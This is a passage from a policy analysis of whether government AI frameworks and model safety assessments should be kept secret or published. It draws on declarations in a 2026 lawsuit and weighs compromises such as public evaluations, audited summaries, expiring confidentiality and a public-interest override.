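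The cyber program is only loosely comparable to AI. Companies send it millions of pieces of machine-readable data, whereas a developer gives CAISI a model and some documents under a negotiated agreement and gets safety advice in return. One lesson that does carry over favors secrecy, which is that losing a contributor does a lot of damage when a few supply nearly everything. CAISI has only five contributors, so it faces the same risk.

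CAISI's own history, however, is some evidence that developers will cooperate even if some test results are published. Three more developers signed agreements with it in May 2026, after it had published results from testing OpenAI's o1. A forced release of a company's own document might still deter them. Leaving these agreements has also become riskier since June, when the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market at short notice. A developer that wants officials' goodwill has a reason to keep cooperating even after an unwelcome disclosure.

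Companies that are legally required to file reports can't stop filing when the reports become public, but they might write less in them. The driverless-car reports could help test this. Waymo and Zoox published detailed accounts of their robotaxi crashes, while Tesla wrote its 17 accounts when it was still claiming confidentiality for them. If publicity makes companies vague, Tesla's accounts should be noticeably more informative than the others, which anyone can now check. Only the state could run a similar test for SB 53, by comparing developers' confidential summaries with their public reports.

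### What secret rules cost

Much of the testimony about the harms of secrecy comes from the 2026 suit over the White House framework. Protect Democracy supported its motion with sworn declarations from people who said they needed the records for their work. These people were helping a litigant that wanted the records released quickly, but some of their accounts are specific enough to be useful.

Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, a small company that makes litigation software with AI models. In the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), he said he was in the middle of a project on June 12 when he discovered that Anthropic's Fable 5 had stopped working. Legion went without the model for 18 days and sued the government before Commerce withdrew its directive. Meanwhile, officials reportedly let about 100 organizations use a related model. Rothrock didn't know how officials had chosen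 them or whether they included his competitors. He was deciding whether to move engineers from product development to building backup systems, and thought the answer depended almost entirely on the framework's contents.

Publishing the framework would have let Rothrock judge how likely another shutdown was, but that would have solved only part of his problem. A shutdown on 90 minutes' notice would still hurt Legion, and the framework might not explain when Commerce will use its export-control powers.

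Tom Chavez, an investor who starts AI companies, argued that hidden rules favor established firms. In the *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026), he compared the framework with European and American privacy laws, which had imposed heavy duties on his earlier companies. Because governments published those laws, entrepreneurs could design businesses to comply with them or start companies that helped others comply. A new company can't do either with a rule that only its larger competitors have read. Chavez gave no figures for lost investment, and he has a financial interest in the answer.

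Other evidence suggests that companies saw the rules as a way to gain an advantage. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes *New York Times* reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt restrictions that cemented their lead. Gold reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

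Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, made a similar argument in a September letter to the President. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and let them capture their regulator. The warning is more convincing for small developers of closed models than for open-source developers, since the framework reportedly doesn't cover open models.

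Secrecy could also lead customers to choose foreign models. In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators argued that companies and foreign governments might turn to Chinese models if they thought a "black-box" process could cut off access to American ones without warning.

Justin Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, wanted to investigate whether officials had favored insiders or political donors. He did not allege that they had. In the *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026), he complained that journalists couldn't find out, because they couldn't compare officials' statements with the text or learn who was taking part.

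Legislators had a similar problem. California was considering SB 813, a bill to create voluntary AI safety standards and approve independent bodies to check models against them. State Senator Josh Becker explained in the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (Becker, 2026) that lawmakers couldn't decide whether to copy, add to or depart from the federal framework without reading it. They also had to worry that federal officials would claim the state's law was preempted. Becker contrasted this with SB 813 itself, from which lawmakers removed a liability provision after consumer advocates read an early draft and objected. Members of Congress have other ways to demand documents, but *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats there were still asking for the framework in October.

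These are good arguments for publishing the government's rules, and the fear that developers will stop sharing is a weak objection to them. The government can publish the criteria it applies to developers without revealing the developers' secrets. To justify keeping those criteria secret, it would have to appeal to national security.

### What secret assessments cost

When an assessment is secret, outsiders can't tell whether anyone did the tests properly or acted on the results. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do or into whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments.

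Giving the assessment to officials solves this only if the developer knows what happened and the officials can check it. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal office that became CAISI, doubts that officials can. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he recalled that his team lacked the money and access to work alongside the companies' engineers, and he thought this was still true. He also noted that Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack on its servers five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. During those five days, even an honest confidential report from OpenAI would have left out the attack.

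Taylor contrasted this with mathematics. When an OpenAI model solved ten open problems that summer, it also produced proofs that anyone could download and check within minutes. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a claim that a model is safe, and withholding the evidence makes checking even harder.

### Narrower forms of secrecy

One compromise is to publish conclusions but withhold methods. The 28 organizations suggested something similar for the framework. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of it, but not its standards, requirements and structure. For an assessment, CAISI could publish whether a model gave an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, and withhold the prompts and the design of the safeguards. This would address the danger from attackers and most of the danger from competitors. The developer could still lose customers over a bad conclusion,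 but that is a weaker reason for secrecy than the loss of a valuable technique. The bigger weakness is that outsiders couldn't reproduce the result and would have to trust it.

Taylor therefore wants methods published too. He proposes that CAISI run a public set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefense, child safety, and tools for tracing where synthetic media came from. He answers the objection that publishing methods would show adversaries what to evade by arguing that the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust them partly because NIST developed standards in the open.

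The analogy is limited because cryptographers design algorithms to stay secure when attackers know how they work, whereas test questions lose much of their value once a developer has trained a model on them. CAISI could publish how it writes and grades its questions while keeping the current ones private. Taylor's other example, a NIST program that has validated cryptographic products against a published standard since 1995, fits better. He suggests that agencies could likewise require AI suppliers to provide evidence from public tests.

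Mandatory public summaries would help people who can't wait for a FOIA request. Becker could have used one before a vote, and a customer could read one before choosing a model. SB 53 already requires them for large developers' released models. But the company decides what its summary emphasizes, and readers can't compare it with the original. Most of that problem would be solved if an independent auditor read the full assessment and confirmed that the summary was fair. The groups that wrote to the Senate wanted mandatory audits, though they didn't propose using them this way. CAISI can already negotiate a summary with a developer, but without a new law, the developer might leave if CAISI insisted on one.

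Confidentiality could also expire. SB 53's exemption has no end date, and even the five years available under a CRADA is a long time for an AI model. A law could instead protect an attack prompt until the developer had fixed the flaw, and a test score until a year after the model's release. Historians and legislators could then check whether officials had acted on what they knew. But disclosure would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model, and the time limit might not make companies more candid, since their lawyers would know in advance when the information would become public. Developers would also ask for extensions whenever a newer model used the same methods, sometimes with good reason.

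A public-interest override, like the one in British law, would help most in the hardest case, where an assessment qualifies for secrecy but reveals a serious danger that the developer and officials have ignored. A judge could order its release without weakening protection for routine documents. But someone would have to know or suspect that the document existed, and a court might take years to rule. An override would also give developers the least certainty. Judges would be more likely to release worse findings, which would give companies a stronger reason to leave those findings out of voluntary assessments.

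That drawback is smaller when the law requires the company to file. Lawmakers could apply an override to mandatory reports, such as SB 53's incident reports, and keep voluntary submissions to CAISI under Exemption 4. A developer could still describe an incident as vaguely as the law allowed, so California would also have to require more detail than SB 53 does now.
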